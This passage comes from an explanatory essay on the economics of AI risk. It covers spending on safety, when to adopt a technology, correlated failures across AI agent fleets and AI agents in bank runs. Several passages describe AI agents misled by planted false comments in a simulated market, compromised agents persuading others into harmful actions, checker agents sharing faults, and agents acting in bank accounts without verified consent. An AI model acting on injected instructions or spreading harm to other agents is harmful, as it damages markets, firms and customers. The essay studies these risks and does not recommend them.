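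In all four cases the cost is more than twice the benefit. Counting all ten years of cost removes the factor of 10 from the test for spending nothing, which lowers the baseline product from 3 to 0.3. Even the first dollar would then return only about 42 cents. With Jones's other baseline inputs, people should spend nothing unless the initial risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. At 5 percent, which was the median answer to some versions of the AI Impacts question, the best amount to spend is about 8 percent of GDP a year. Some spending would be optimal in roughly 15 percent of the simulations, instead of 67 percent.

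This result reflects a pessimistic baseline, in which spending a year of American output, about $29 trillion, reduces the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point, so it doesn't show that safety work is a waste of money. Nobody has measured how effective such spending would actually be. Jones's lower bound uses an effectiveness of 0.01, while his baseline implies 0.275 at the best level of spending. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, questions the 0.01 and asks what such an investment would consist of.

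It is easier to calculate how effective the spending would have to be to justify its cost. There are about 340 million Americans, so at $10 million per life, lowering extinction risk by one percentage point is worth $34 trillion to them. A $100 billion program is therefore worth its cost if it lowers the risk by about 0.003 percentage points. If the risk is 1 percent, that means removing 1/340 of it. Spending $100 billion every year for ten years would have to remove about 3 percent of that risk.

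That seems a much safer basis for a decision than 15.8 percent of GDP. In slides from August 2025, Jones ends with the more modest claim that $100 billion, a third of 1 percent of GDP, is "straightforward to justify". If his lower bound of 1.8 percent is the share of one year's output to spend in total, it still supports spending about 0.18 percent a year over a decade, or some $50 billion a year.

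### What the world spends now

Actual spending is far lower. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a 2025 New York Times column, cites an estimate by the software engineer Stephen McAleese that the world spent a little over $100 million in 2024 on reducing existential risk from AI. He used grant databases, which do not record everything AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

Spending has grown since then, but the newest figures cover only individual funders. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin* of mid-2026, the charity adviser Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, and is on course to direct about $350 million in 2026. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, gave away around $1 billion in 2025 across about a dozen causes, including AI safety. The bulletin counts 184 grants from Coefficient Giving's AI fund that year but doesn't give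 their total value.

Even if the world's total were $1 billion, it would be only a hundredth of $100 billion. For comparison, Lashkari puts American spending on climate change mitigation at 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP, or very roughly $200 billion to $350 billion a year.

Good projects may soon be scarcer than money. PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, cites an estimate that philanthropists hold roughly $370 billion that could go to any cause, and asks how much of it AI safety could use well. If a field grows a hundredfold in a few years, the last dollar probably achieves much less than the first. The break-even test for $100 billion therefore needs an estimate of the whole program's effect, and the past successes of small grants are a poor guide to that.

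Chevalier uses asteroid defence to estimate what governments will pay to prevent extinction. She puts the American cost at a generous $3 billion and guesses that the spending cut each American's risk of death over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. That means about 4,100 expected deaths avoided at roughly $0.75 million each, whereas Jones values the same lives at $7.5 million. The low cost per life could mean only that the project was a bargain, so her conclusion that the country underspends depends on her assumption that further money would have been equally effective. But no country outside the US and Europe spends a meaningful amount on asteroid defence, which supports her point about free-riding.

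### The case without future generations

Many arguments for spending more to reduce catastrophic risks appeal to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, try to show that governments can justify spending more without this argument. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together.

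Toby Ord's estimates of catastrophic risk over the next century are 10 percent for AI, 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war and 3 percent for engineered pandemics. Together, they imply a risk of about 1.85 percent per decade. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five billion of the world's nine billion people, so the average American's risk of dying in one is about 1 percent per decade, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

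They then list measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, such as better protective equipment, vaccine prototypes, arms control and AI safety research. They assume that the whole set would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The rest of the calculation deliberately uses unfavourable inputs:

- Each American's risk of death falls by 5/9 of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points. Among 330 million people, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
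- At $7 million per life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit comes only after ten years and the discount rate is 7 percent, the present value is $646 billion.

About 80 percent of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Those life-years alone are worth $517 billion, more than the cost. Shulman and Thornley consider it more realistic to assume a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate. With these inputs, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

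Shulman and Thornley's result depends on their assumption that the measures would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. They defend the figure by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit the evidence about ours. They think it plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of these worlds. This figure is a judgment rather than a measurement. It makes each dollar about twenty times as effective as in Jones's baseline, which explains most of the difference between their result and the corrected version of his.

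We can also conclude little about AI alone from their result, because AI safety accounts for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion they itemize, and biological defences account for most of the rest. On their conservative inputs, that $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Ord's figures imply an AI risk of about 1 percent per decade, so the spending would have to remove only about a seven-hundredth of that risk to break even.

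Ordinary cost-benefit analysis also sets an upper limit on spending. Shulman and Thornley think that a government which gave overwhelming weight to future generations would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would not accept this. They argue that a policy based on what present citizens are willing to pay would achieve almost as much of the possible reduction in existential risk. International cooperation could raise the limit. Under their conservative assumptions, a $1 trillion measure that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would fail a cost-benefit test for the US alone but could pass for a group of countries that shared the cost.

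### Why waiting can pay

Jones's results suggest that time can partly replace money. When he assumes the danger arrives in 20 years instead of five, people spend 10.2 percent of GDP a year instead of 16.9 percent and end up with a lower risk. The units problem affects these percentages too, but more years of work at the same annual cost still remove more risk. In practice, spending and waiting are hard to separate because, as Lashkari points out, most proposals for making AI safer would also affect its development.

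An example shows when delay is worthwhile. Suppose a technology would bring $10 billion a year for ten years, but there is a 10 percent chance that using it would cause a single irreversible loss of $250 billion. One year of study would reveal whether it is dangerous.

- Adopting it now is worth 100 − 0.1 × 250 = $75 billion.
- Waiting a year and adopting it only if it is safe is worth 0.9 × 90 = $81 billion.

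Waiting is better here, but if the loss were below $190 billion, adopting now would be better. If the year of study revealed nothing, waiting would just lose a year of benefits. Reversibility matters as much. If people who adopted a dangerous version could stop after one year, having gained $10 billion and lost $20 billion, adopting now would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 10 = $89 billion, which is more than waiting would be worth.

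In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) build these elements into a model of a whole economy. Each sector can use an old technology or a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw that leads to a disaster, such as mass unemployment or disruptive cyberattacks. After a disaster, some sectors cannot go back to the old technology and suffer the damage permanently. The damage is proportional to the new technology's productivity, because a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it.

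Society starts with a 20 percent belief that the flaw exists. If it exists, it shows itself after 20 years on average. Every year without a disaster is therefore mildly good news, and the belief falls to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. A sector should adopt the new technology when the gain this year exceeds the expected loss:

N − O > p × λ × h × [O / (ρ − g_O) + (d − 1) × N / (ρ − g_N)]

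N and O are the sector's output with the new and the old technology, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. The current probability assigned to the flaw is p, and λ is the yearly chance that the flaw, if it exists, causes the disaster, here 5 percent. The share of sectors that cannot switch back, h, is 0.5, and the discount rate, ρ, is 4 percent. Damage is d times output, with d running from 1 in the safest sector to 5 in the most dangerous. The first term in the brackets is the old output that a trapped sector loses forever, and the second is the damage beyond what the new technology produces.

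With the old technology growing by 2 percent a year, the formula gives the following shares of sectors that should be using the new technology if no disaster has happened.

| Years since the start | New technology grows by 2.6 percent | New technology grows by 3.8 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 percent | 5 percent |
| 30 | 29 percent | 14 percent |
| 40 | 78 percent | 30 percent |
| 50 | 100 percent | 58 percent |
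| 60 | 100 percent | 100 percent |

Adoption is slow at first and then speeds up as a flaw comes to seem less likely and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows. The planner in the model cares only about the average result, so the initial caution comes entirely from the value of learning, rather than risk aversion, before making an irreversible choice.

More surprisingly, the model implies that a better technology should spread more slowly. Faster growth makes the damage grow faster, while a short delay sacrifices little of an enormous future's value. But this result depends heavily on the assumption that the damage in trapped sectors is permanent. With growth at 2.6 percent, permanent damage counts as about 71 years of today's damage, and at 3.8 percent it counts as 500 years. If society could repair the damage within 20 years, it would count as less than 20 years of today's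 damage. The model also cannot assess the 10 or 30 percent growth in the previous section's models, because it gives the future infinite value at growth rates of 4 percent or more.

The paradox disappears when the damage is smaller than the sector's output. Adoption should still be gradual, but it should be quicker when growth is faster. But any chance that the damage is large makes it best to wait longer, even if the expected damage is small.

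### Why firms move too early

Private firms in the model follow the same rule as the planner but count only the damage they suffer themselves. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, the damage in a sector is four times output, but a firm there bears damage of only twice its output. With the slower-growing technology, the firm adopts after about 29 years, while the planner would have it wait about 40.

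Sectors can also adopt the technology in the wrong order. A social media company might profit from AI-generated disinformation that does great harm to democracy, and would then be among the first to adopt when it should be among the last. A tax on using the technology, set separately for each sector, would correct both the timing and the order. The firm in the example would owe about 19 percent of its output in year 30. Liability for harm could have a similar effect.

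A single tax rate for all sectors delays adoption but cannot change the order in which sectors adopt the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest a regulatory sandbox, in which low-risk sectors choose freely whether to adopt and the most dangerous ones must wait until the risk is low enough. This requires regulators to know roughly which uses are dangerous, which is less demanding than knowing the probability of disaster.

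### What delay costs

Their model includes output and damage but leaves out medicine. If AI halved the death rate, as in the hopeful case of Jones's growth model, an extra 0.5 percent of the population would die for each year of delay. Jones considers that as bad as adding half a percentage point to the risk of extinction. Shulman and Thornley, who favour much more spending on safety, also warn that very cautious regulation could deprive people alive today of cures.

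Delay also lowers income. If AI raises growth from 2 to 4 percent, a one-year delay leaves output about 2 percent lower in every later year. How much this loss matters depends on γ. Lashkari cites research on how the value of a statistical life rises with income. In Jones's framework, that research implies a γ of about 0.3 to 0.8. Lost growth would then matter much more than at a γ of 2.

AI might also reduce other dangers. Ord's estimates for nuclear war and engineered pandemics together imply a risk of about 0.8 percent per decade. If AI could halve that risk, for example through faster vaccines and better detection of new pathogens, a ten-year delay would add 0.4 percentage points of catastrophic risk. This benefit of AI would shrink or disappear if AI also made deadly viruses easier to design.

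Restrictions can slow useful work too. Gans (2024) cites a study by Galasso and Luo that found patenting on medical implants fell by 35 percent after a potential extension of product liability.

Gans also studies how fast society should adopt AI while its harms are uncertain, and the answer depends on how society learns about those harms. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns at the same speed regardless of how many sectors use the technology, so it can learn while it waits. If people discover harms mainly through use, waiting delays the discovery. It can then be better to adopt early, particularly where people can reverse the decision. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that society may learn from early use, but add that early adoption could also increase the risk. They mention trials in a few sectors as a topic for future work.

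### What the choice depends on

The case for waiting is strongest when a use of AI is hard to reverse and researchers can study its dangers without deploying it widely. The case is weaker for a tool that screens X-rays, because a hospital can stop using it and its errors show up mainly in practice. Deploying a system that could escape human control is hard to reverse, and researchers can study its dangers beforehand to the extent that laboratory tests reveal how it would behave outside the laboratory.

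For the general systems that worry Jones, the benefits and drawbacks of a pause can both be measured as changes in the risk of death. Suppose AI carries a 5 percent risk of extinction, and each year of safety work before deployment removes a tenth of it. The first year of waiting then lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points. If AI would immediately halve a 1 percent annual death rate, waiting that year also forgoes a reduction of 0.5 points, so the two effects cancel out. If the extinction risk is 1 percent, the year of waiting removes only 0.1 points, too little to justify the delay. But if AI would at first cut the death rate by only a tenth, waiting would also forgo only 0.1 points. Lost income makes waiting less attractive, while any concern for future generations makes it more so. Jones's modest allowance for one future generation triples the value of preventing extinction.

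Jones suggests concentrating on narrow AI, such as systems for medical research, which would reduce the number of lives lost to a pause on more general systems.

A pause also has to reduce the danger worldwide. Chevalier expects that if the US restricted AI development, other countries might speed up theirs, particularly poorer ones that value the extra income more. This is less of a problem for safety research, because other countries can use its results even if they didn't fund it.

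## Why might many AI agents fail at the same time?

The models so far treat the probability of a catastrophe as a single number. For AI agents, that probability depends partly on whether they fail one at a time or together. In this section, a catastrophe is a loss large enough to ruin a company or, if many companies run similar agents, to damage a whole industry.

### A thousand agents

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents for a year. Each has a 1 percent chance of failing, and each failure costs $1 million, so the expected loss is 1,000 × 0.01 × $1 million = $10 million.

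If the failures are independent, their number follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 3.1. In 99 percent of years there are at most 18 failures, so the 99 percent value at risk is $18 million. The 99 percent expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1 percent of years, is about $19 million, roughly twice the loss in an ordinary year.

Now suppose all the agents run on the same model, and a hidden fault in it makes all of them fail in the same year with a probability of 0.5 percent. For each agent still to fail 1 percent of the time, the chance s of a separate failure in any other year must satisfy

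0.005 + 0.995 × s = 0.01

so s is about 0.5 percent. The expected loss is still $10 million, half from the shared fault and half from separate failures.

The value at risk falls to $12 million. Losses may exceed the value at risk in 1 percent of years, and the shared fault accounts for half of those years. Separate failures are now half as common, and more than 12 of them occur in less than 0.5 percent of years. As in the 100-year example, the size of the largest loss does not affect the value at risk.

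It greatly raises the expected shortfall. Half of the worst 1 percent of years now cost $1 billion each, and the other half cost $12.6 million on average. The expected shortfall is therefore (1,000 + 12.6) / 2, or about $506 million.

| Measure | Independent failures | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $10 million | $10 million |
| 99 percent value at risk | $18 million | $12 million |
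| 99 percent expected shortfall | $19 million | $506 million |

A manager who relied on value at risk would conclude that sharing a model had made the company a third safer. Value at risk also jumps from $13 million at the 99.4 percent confidence level to $1 billion at 99.6 percent. A good track record is no more reassuring here than in the 100-year example, because the company has a 90 percent chance of going 20 years without seeing the shared fault.

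### Why adding more agents doesn't help

Pooling normally makes losses more predictable. The next table shows the 99 percent expected shortfall per agent as the company adds agents.

| Number of agents | Independent failures | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $44,000 | $517,000 |
| 1,000 | $19,000 | $506,000 |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | $504,000 |
| No limit | $10,000 | $503,000 |

With independent failures, the figure falls towards the expected loss of $10,000 per agent. With a shared fault it hardly moves. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a general version of this result. They are Federal Reserve researchers, but the monograph is preliminary and gives only their own views. As the number of agents grows, expected shortfall per agent approaches a floor of

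M × p / (1 − τ) + μ

Here p is the chance of the shared fault, M is the loss it causes per agent, μ is the average separate loss per agent, and τ is the confidence level. The formula holds when p is at most 1 − τ. In the example it gives $1 million × 0.005 / 0.01 + $5,000 = $505,000, slightly more than the figure in the table, because the formula adds separate losses even in a year when every agent has already failed.

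The proof relies on the law of large numbers. Separate losses average out as the fleet grows, but the shared loss hits each agent equally, so averaging doesn't reduce it. Bank supervisors know the effect from loan portfolios, where a recession hits many borrowers at once.

The theorem assumes that a shared fault exists and that neither its probability nor the average agent's exposure to it falls as the fleet grows, so it isn't evidence that such faults are likely. Nagaraj and Lee chose all their numbers for illustration. They concede that a fleet may have had only one system-wide failure in its history, or none, which makes the most important input the hardest to estimate.

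The floor can also be lower than in the example. In one of the paper's simulations, a single agent needs $2,245 of capital to cover losses at the 99 percent level. Pooling 256 agents reduces this to $153 each if they are independent and $782 each if they share a model, so sharing a model weakens the benefit of pooling but doesn't eliminate it.

Their boldest claim is that monitoring cannot lower the floor for irreversible harm. Only removing the agents' ability to cause it, or reducing the share of agents exposed to the fault, would help. This follows from their assumption that checks happen only after the harmful action. If a reviewer can stop a payment before it leaves the company, review lowers the floor too, as they accept in their discussion of a single agent. A reviewer that blocked 90 percent of the harmful actions would cut the billion-dollar loss to $100 million, provided it did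 not have the same fault.

### Do models make the same mistakes?

Companies often use one agent to check another, but copies of the same model can be poor checkers of each other. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to a second, and scored the results with fixed rules. When both agents were copies of one Mistral model, both failed in 90 percent of the missions where at least one failed. In the 1,000-agent example, any two agents both fail in only 34 percent of the years where at least one fails.

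Some of the overlap may come from the second agent inheriting the first one's errors. But the link weakened significantly when the researchers replaced one of the copies with a different model, so shared weaknesses probably explain part of the overlap. Choosing a model from another company did not weaken the link further. The study is a preprint by independent researchers, though they registered their hypotheses in advance and reported that the one about using another company's model had failed.

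Suppose two agents check payments and each overlooks 5 percent of the fraudulent ones. If their errors are independent, only 0.25 percent of the fraudulent payments get past both. If their errors overlap as much as the Mistral copies' did, 4.7 percent get past both, so the second agent catches little of the fraud that the first missed. Two agents that each overlook 10 percent but make independent errors would together miss only 1 percent.

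Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove that it can lower the overall quality of decisions even without an unexpected shock, and even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than any decision-maker's alternative.

Different models also share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the rate was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent expected from random guessing. Among 349 models on another, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

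Losses depend more on whether models are wrong on the same questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured this directly by testing fifteen models. All fifteen got the same 1.6 percent of questions wrong. If fifteen models each missed half of all questions and their errors were independent, only 0.003 percent of questions would be missed by all fifteen. A majority vote among the tested models scored 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent.

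Part of this overlap comes from the questions rather than the models, because some questions are hard for everyone and others are defective. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, but flaws in the test caused some of this agreement.

More capable models may still fail at the same time. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each trade that responded to the gap between price and true value. The remaining parts were more closely correlated between more capable models, whether or not the same company had made them. Averaging across models, however many, would remove only about half of this variation.

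I would not read this as proof that capable models share more errors. The scenarios also varied price trends, volatility and analysts' views, so some of the correlation may reflect sensible reactions to the same information. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks.

### From shared errors to simultaneous failures

These tests give every model the same task, but agents at different companies mostly do different work. If 1,000 agents have the same weakness but receive the input that exposes it on different days, their failures may be spread over years. They fail together only if something reaches them all at once, such as a bad update, a malicious message or a false news story.

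Ross and colleagues tested one such trigger in a simulated market with a single asset. When the agents had accurate information, replacing random traders with agents brought prices closer to the asset's true value. The researchers then showed every agent the same comments, insisting the asset was worth 25 to 30 percent less than its stated value. The agents' agreement, which had made prices more accurate, now made them less accurate. With only AI agents trading, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the level in a market of random traders. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured whether they followed instructions.

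In hiring, many companies face the same inputs because people apply to several of them. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) cites a figure that over 60 percent of Fortune 100 companies use the same service to screen résumés. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked people independently at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm instead ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got no interview.

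That comparison overstates the harm, since some applicants are unsuitable and good judges should agree about them. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture makes every employer more likely to reject the same person. Raghavan also co-authored the 2021 theorem. They argue that the popular analogy with farming, where a single crop species can fail completely, is not enough to condemn shared algorithms.

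### When agents react to one another

Agents can also fail together because they copy each other. Suppose that whenever the others' average harm rises by 1, an agent raises its own by λ, a number between 0 and 1. An initial increase of 1 leads to a further increase of λ, then λ², and so on, which adds up to

1 + λ + λ² + … = 1 / (1 − λ)

If λ is 0.5, the total is 2. Nagaraj and Lee show that this multiplier applies to both the expected loss and the floor. Constant deference therefore increases an existing shared risk but doesn't create one. In a large fleet without a shared fault, it raises the average loss but leaves almost no tail.

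The model also has no ceiling on losses. In the 1,000-agent example, the shared fault already makes every agent fail, so deference couldn't double the billion-dollar loss. The multiplier is a better fit for quantities that can keep growing, such as the size of orders in a market, than for failures that happen once.

The result changes if agents defer to one another more under stress. In Nagaraj and Lee's illustration, every agent runs a different model, but λ rises from 0.1 to 0.6 in the 3 percent of periods when conditions are bad. Average harm in those periods is 2.25 times the normal level, and the 95 percent expected shortfall is about 70 percent above the expected loss however many agents there are. Using different models does not reduce this risk. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that nobody has tested whether AI agents become more deferential under stress.

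Experiments have given mixed results on how readily AI agents follow a crowd. Nagaraj and Lee describe a 2025 study in which Hansen and Lee repeated a classic experiment on financial professionals, using language models in their place. The models followed their own information in 61 to 97 percent of decisions, compared with 46 to 51 percent for people. But when the researchers swapped the colour labels so that red meant good news, about a quarter of all decisions became outright errors, even though the stated probabilities had not changed. Such sensitivity to labels could mislead many agents at once, even if none of them copied the others.

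Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, found much stronger herding than Hansen and Lee did. Their agents recommended unfamiliar songs. Among agents that could see how often others had recommended each song, choices snowballed and drifted away from the songs' own appeal. The groups were generally far more prone to herding than groups of people and less able to correct themselves. The two studies may differ because Hansen and Lee's agents had private evidence with known odds, while nobody can work out the correct opinion of a song. Agents may be most likely to copy each other when they have the least evidence.

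A fault can also spread from agent to agent. How far it spreads depends on how many others each compromised agent compromises on average. If that average is 0.8, an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches about 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 agents. If it is above 1, the outbreak can reach a large share of the fleet.

Nagaraj and Lee point out that agents can spread harm by persuasion as well as through shared passwords and software. If each compromised agent infects 0.8 others through technical links and persuades another 0.4 to take the same harmful action, the total is 1.2, and an outbreak that takes hold reaches 31 percent of the fleet. Securing only the technical links would not address persuasion. The two numbers can be added only if persuaded agents go on to spread the fault by both routes. If they can only persuade others, the outbreak in this example stays small.

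Groups of agents could in principle catch each other's mistakes rather than fail together. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) covers 3,211 failed runs, in which agents often agreed on an answer without checking it. In 78.6 percent of the runs, the agents failed to recover from an error and also reached agreement in a faulty way. The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often groups correct their own mistakes.

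### What keeps failures apart

The obvious remedy is to use several suppliers. If the company divides its 1,000 agents equally among four models, each with an independent 0.5 percent chance of a shared fault, the expected loss stays at $10 million and the expected shortfall falls from $506 million to about $259 million. But a company that managed its risk by value at risk would reject this safer arrangement, because that measure rises from $12 million to $254 million. It rises because the chance that at least one of the four models fails is now about 2 percent.

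The benefit depends on the four faults being independent, and the number of suppliers may overstate how diverse a system is, according to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). Companies would therefore have to measure how often their models fail together. Using a variety of models need not reduce accuracy, however. Earlier research summarized in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) found that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases.

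Agents that run on the same model can differ in their instructions, data and tools. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an earlier study of more than 1,600 runs, which traced 79 percent of failures in multi-agent systems to specification and coordination rather than to the limits of the underlying model. If companies design their own specifications and coordination, these failures need not happen at the same time. Companies that buy the same ready-made agent share its design as well as its model, so their agents could fail together.

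Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), were surprised to find that building on a shared model did not always make outcomes more uniform. Outcomes were less uniform when developers retrained the model for each task than when they only added a simple classifier on top. This is evidence that how developers adapt a shared model can matter, but weaker evidence of how much it matters now, because the experiments used much older models than those behind today's agents.

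Installing updates in stages helps with faults that appear quickly. Suppose the shared fault always arrives in an update, and the company installs each update on 50 agents first. If this trial reveals four in five faults before the other agents receive them, the chance of losing $1 billion falls from 0.5 to 0.1 percent a year, and the expected shortfall falls to about $128 million. The trial would miss a fault that has no effect until a particular message or market event triggers it.

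Finally, a shared model may be better. If the alternative is separate models whose agents fail independently 2 percent of the time, the expected loss doubles to $20 million, while the expected shortfall is only about $33 million. The shared model then saves $10 million a year on average but carries a 1 in 200 chance of losing $1 billion. A very large company could reasonably accept that, but one with $500 million of capital would be risking its survival.

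Ross and colleagues see a collective action problem here, because each company has reason to choose the most capable model even if everyone would be safer with more variety. A large company or a government can absorb one billion-dollar loss, but it may face a hundred such losses in the same year if a hundred companies have chosen the same model.

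## Could AI agents make financial crises worse?

In this section, "catastrophe" means a financial crisis. Banks and investment funds owe each other money and own many of the same assets, so an AI failure at a few of them can also damage firms that never used the faulty model.

Financial crises usually grow out of heavy borrowing, a rush into the safest assets, and uncertainty about which firms are sound. AI agents could make these problems more dangerous, even if they don't add a new cause. They could withdraw deposits faster, sell the same assets simultaneously, collude, or help attackers disable many institutions at once.

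The evidence so far consists mostly of simulations, officials' warnings and experience with older trading programs. Michael Barr, a US Federal Reserve governor, gave four speeches on AI within a year, most recently *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), he said that traders did not yet widely use generative AI for autonomous trading.

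### Why it can be rational to join a run

A bank lends out most of its deposits for years but promises to repay its depositors at any time. Suppose 100 customers have each deposited $1. The bank holds $20 in cash and loans that will eventually repay $90, so it is solvent with $10 to spare. But if it has to sell loans quickly, buyers pay only 60 cents on the dollar.

If 35 customers withdraw their money, the bank pays out its $20 in cash and raises the other $15 by selling $25 of loans. The remaining loans will repay $65, exactly enough for the 65 customers who stayed. If 50 customers withdraw, the bank has to sell $50 of loans, leaving only $40 for the 50 who stayed. If everyone tries to withdraw, cash and hurried loan sales raise only $20 + 0.6 × $90 = $74, and the last 26 customers get nothing.

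A customer who expects fewer than 35 people to withdraw their money can safely keep theirs in the bank, but one who expects 50 to withdraw should hurry to do the same, even if they are certain that the bank's loans are sound. Either expectation can come true if enough customers share it, so a rumour can cause a solvent bank to fail.

Faster withdrawals don't change the threshold of 35 customers, but they leave less time to keep the bank below it. Suppose the bank needs three hours to arrange an emergency loan from the central bank. If five customers leave every hour, 15 have left by the time the loan arrives, and the bank has paid them from its own cash. If five leave every minute, the bank reaches the threshold after seven minutes and runs out of money after fifteen.

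Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) reports that Barr described this danger in his speech. Until now, customers have had to order each transfer themselves. An agent could notice a better interest rate or a sign of trouble and move the money immediately. If many customers used similar agents, a run could unfold within minutes, before banks or regulators could respond.

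People with phones can already do much of this. On March 9, 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew about $42 billion, roughly a quarter of its deposits. The bank could not keep up with those withdrawals, and agents would make such runs faster.

Customers who don't have an agent also come under pressure to get one. If other people's agents can empty a bank in fifteen minutes, someone who reads the news in the evening will be too late to withdraw their money. Deposit insurance weakens this motive because insured customers get their money back anyway, but their agents may still move deposits in search of higher interest.

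A bank with $100 billion in deposits that pays 1 percent interest when the market pays 4 percent saves $3 billion a year because its customers don't move their money. If agents were ready to move half of it, the bank would have to pay $1.5 billion more in interest or replace $50 billion of deposits. Customers would benefit, but the bank would lose some of the stable, cheap funding that lets it make long-term loans.

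Barr said that large banks had found agents trying to act in customers' accounts when the banks could not verify that the agents were genuine or that the customers had consented. He named no banks and gave no number of incidents, according to Infobae. This is evidence that agents have reached retail banking, but not that they have contributed to a run.

Barr wants banks to demand strict authentication, explicit consent for each action and technical limits on what an agent can do. Requiring customers to approve every transfer would also slow a bank run, but it would remove much of the convenience of having an agent.

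### Two kinds of AI in a simulated run

Investment funds can suffer runs too. A mutual fund pools investors' money and promises to buy back their shares at the current price. When its assets are hard to sell quickly, the investors who stay bear the cost of paying those who leave. In the next table, 100 investors each own a share worth $1, and the fund gets 80 cents for each dollar of assets it sells in a hurry.

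| Investors who redeem | Assets the fund must sell | Left for each remaining share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $12.50 | $0.97 |
| 30 | $37.50 | $0.89 |
| 50 | $62.50 | $0.75 |
| 70 | $87.50 | $0.42 |
| 80 | $100 | nothing |

*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), gave two types of AI investor a decision of this kind. Each investor could redeem or stay, without knowing how the economy would develop or what the others would do.

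One type used Q-learning, a form of trial-and-error learning. The program estimates how much each action is worth, adjusts that estimate after every result, and increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimate. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a shorter account of the research, uses Q-learning to represent the learning systems common in algorithmic trading. The other type was a large language model, which reasoned from a written description of the situation.

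The Q-learning investors coordinated well: nearly all of them stayed or redeemed together. But when there was a risk of default, they redeemed too often, even when economic conditions did not justify it. The language models behaved more like the rational investors in textbooks and avoided needless panic redemptions. However, they made different predictions about what the others would do, which led to partial withdrawals of unpredictable size.

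Trial-and-error learning may explain some of the Q-learners' pessimism. Suppose staying pays $1.10 with 95 percent probability and nothing otherwise, an average of $1.045, while redeeming always pays $1. A program that starts with the correct estimate for staying and gives each new result a weight of 10 percent lowers that estimate to $0.94 after one default. It then switches to redeeming, and since it rarely stays, it gets few chances to correct the error. A language model given the odds in its instructions doesn't have to learn them by trial and error.

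Disagreement among the language models can protect a bank or a fund. The bank in the earlier example survives if no more than 35 of its 100 customers withdraw. If each customer's agent has an independent 25 percent chance of withdrawing, more than 35 withdraw only about 1 percent of the time. If all the agents act together with the same 25 percent chance, the bank fails 25 percent of the time, even though an average of 25 customers withdraw in both cases.

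But if the chance of withdrawing rises to 40 percent, the bank fails about 82 percent of the time when agents act independently and only 40 percent of the time when they act together. Independence therefore protects a bank when few customers want to withdraw, but makes failure more likely when too many do.

It is still unclear whether language models herd less than people, because the two experiments in the previous section, Hansen and Lee's and the one on song recommendations, suggest opposite answers. Agents could also join a bank run without copying each other, if the same false information misled them all. False comments misled every trader in Ross and colleagues' simulated market, and those comments could just as easily have been about the health of a bank.

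The results from *Ex Machina* may not apply directly to real companies, which can combine the two architectures. A language model might read the news and pass its conclusions to a program that learned to trade by trial and error, and the combination might not behave like either part.

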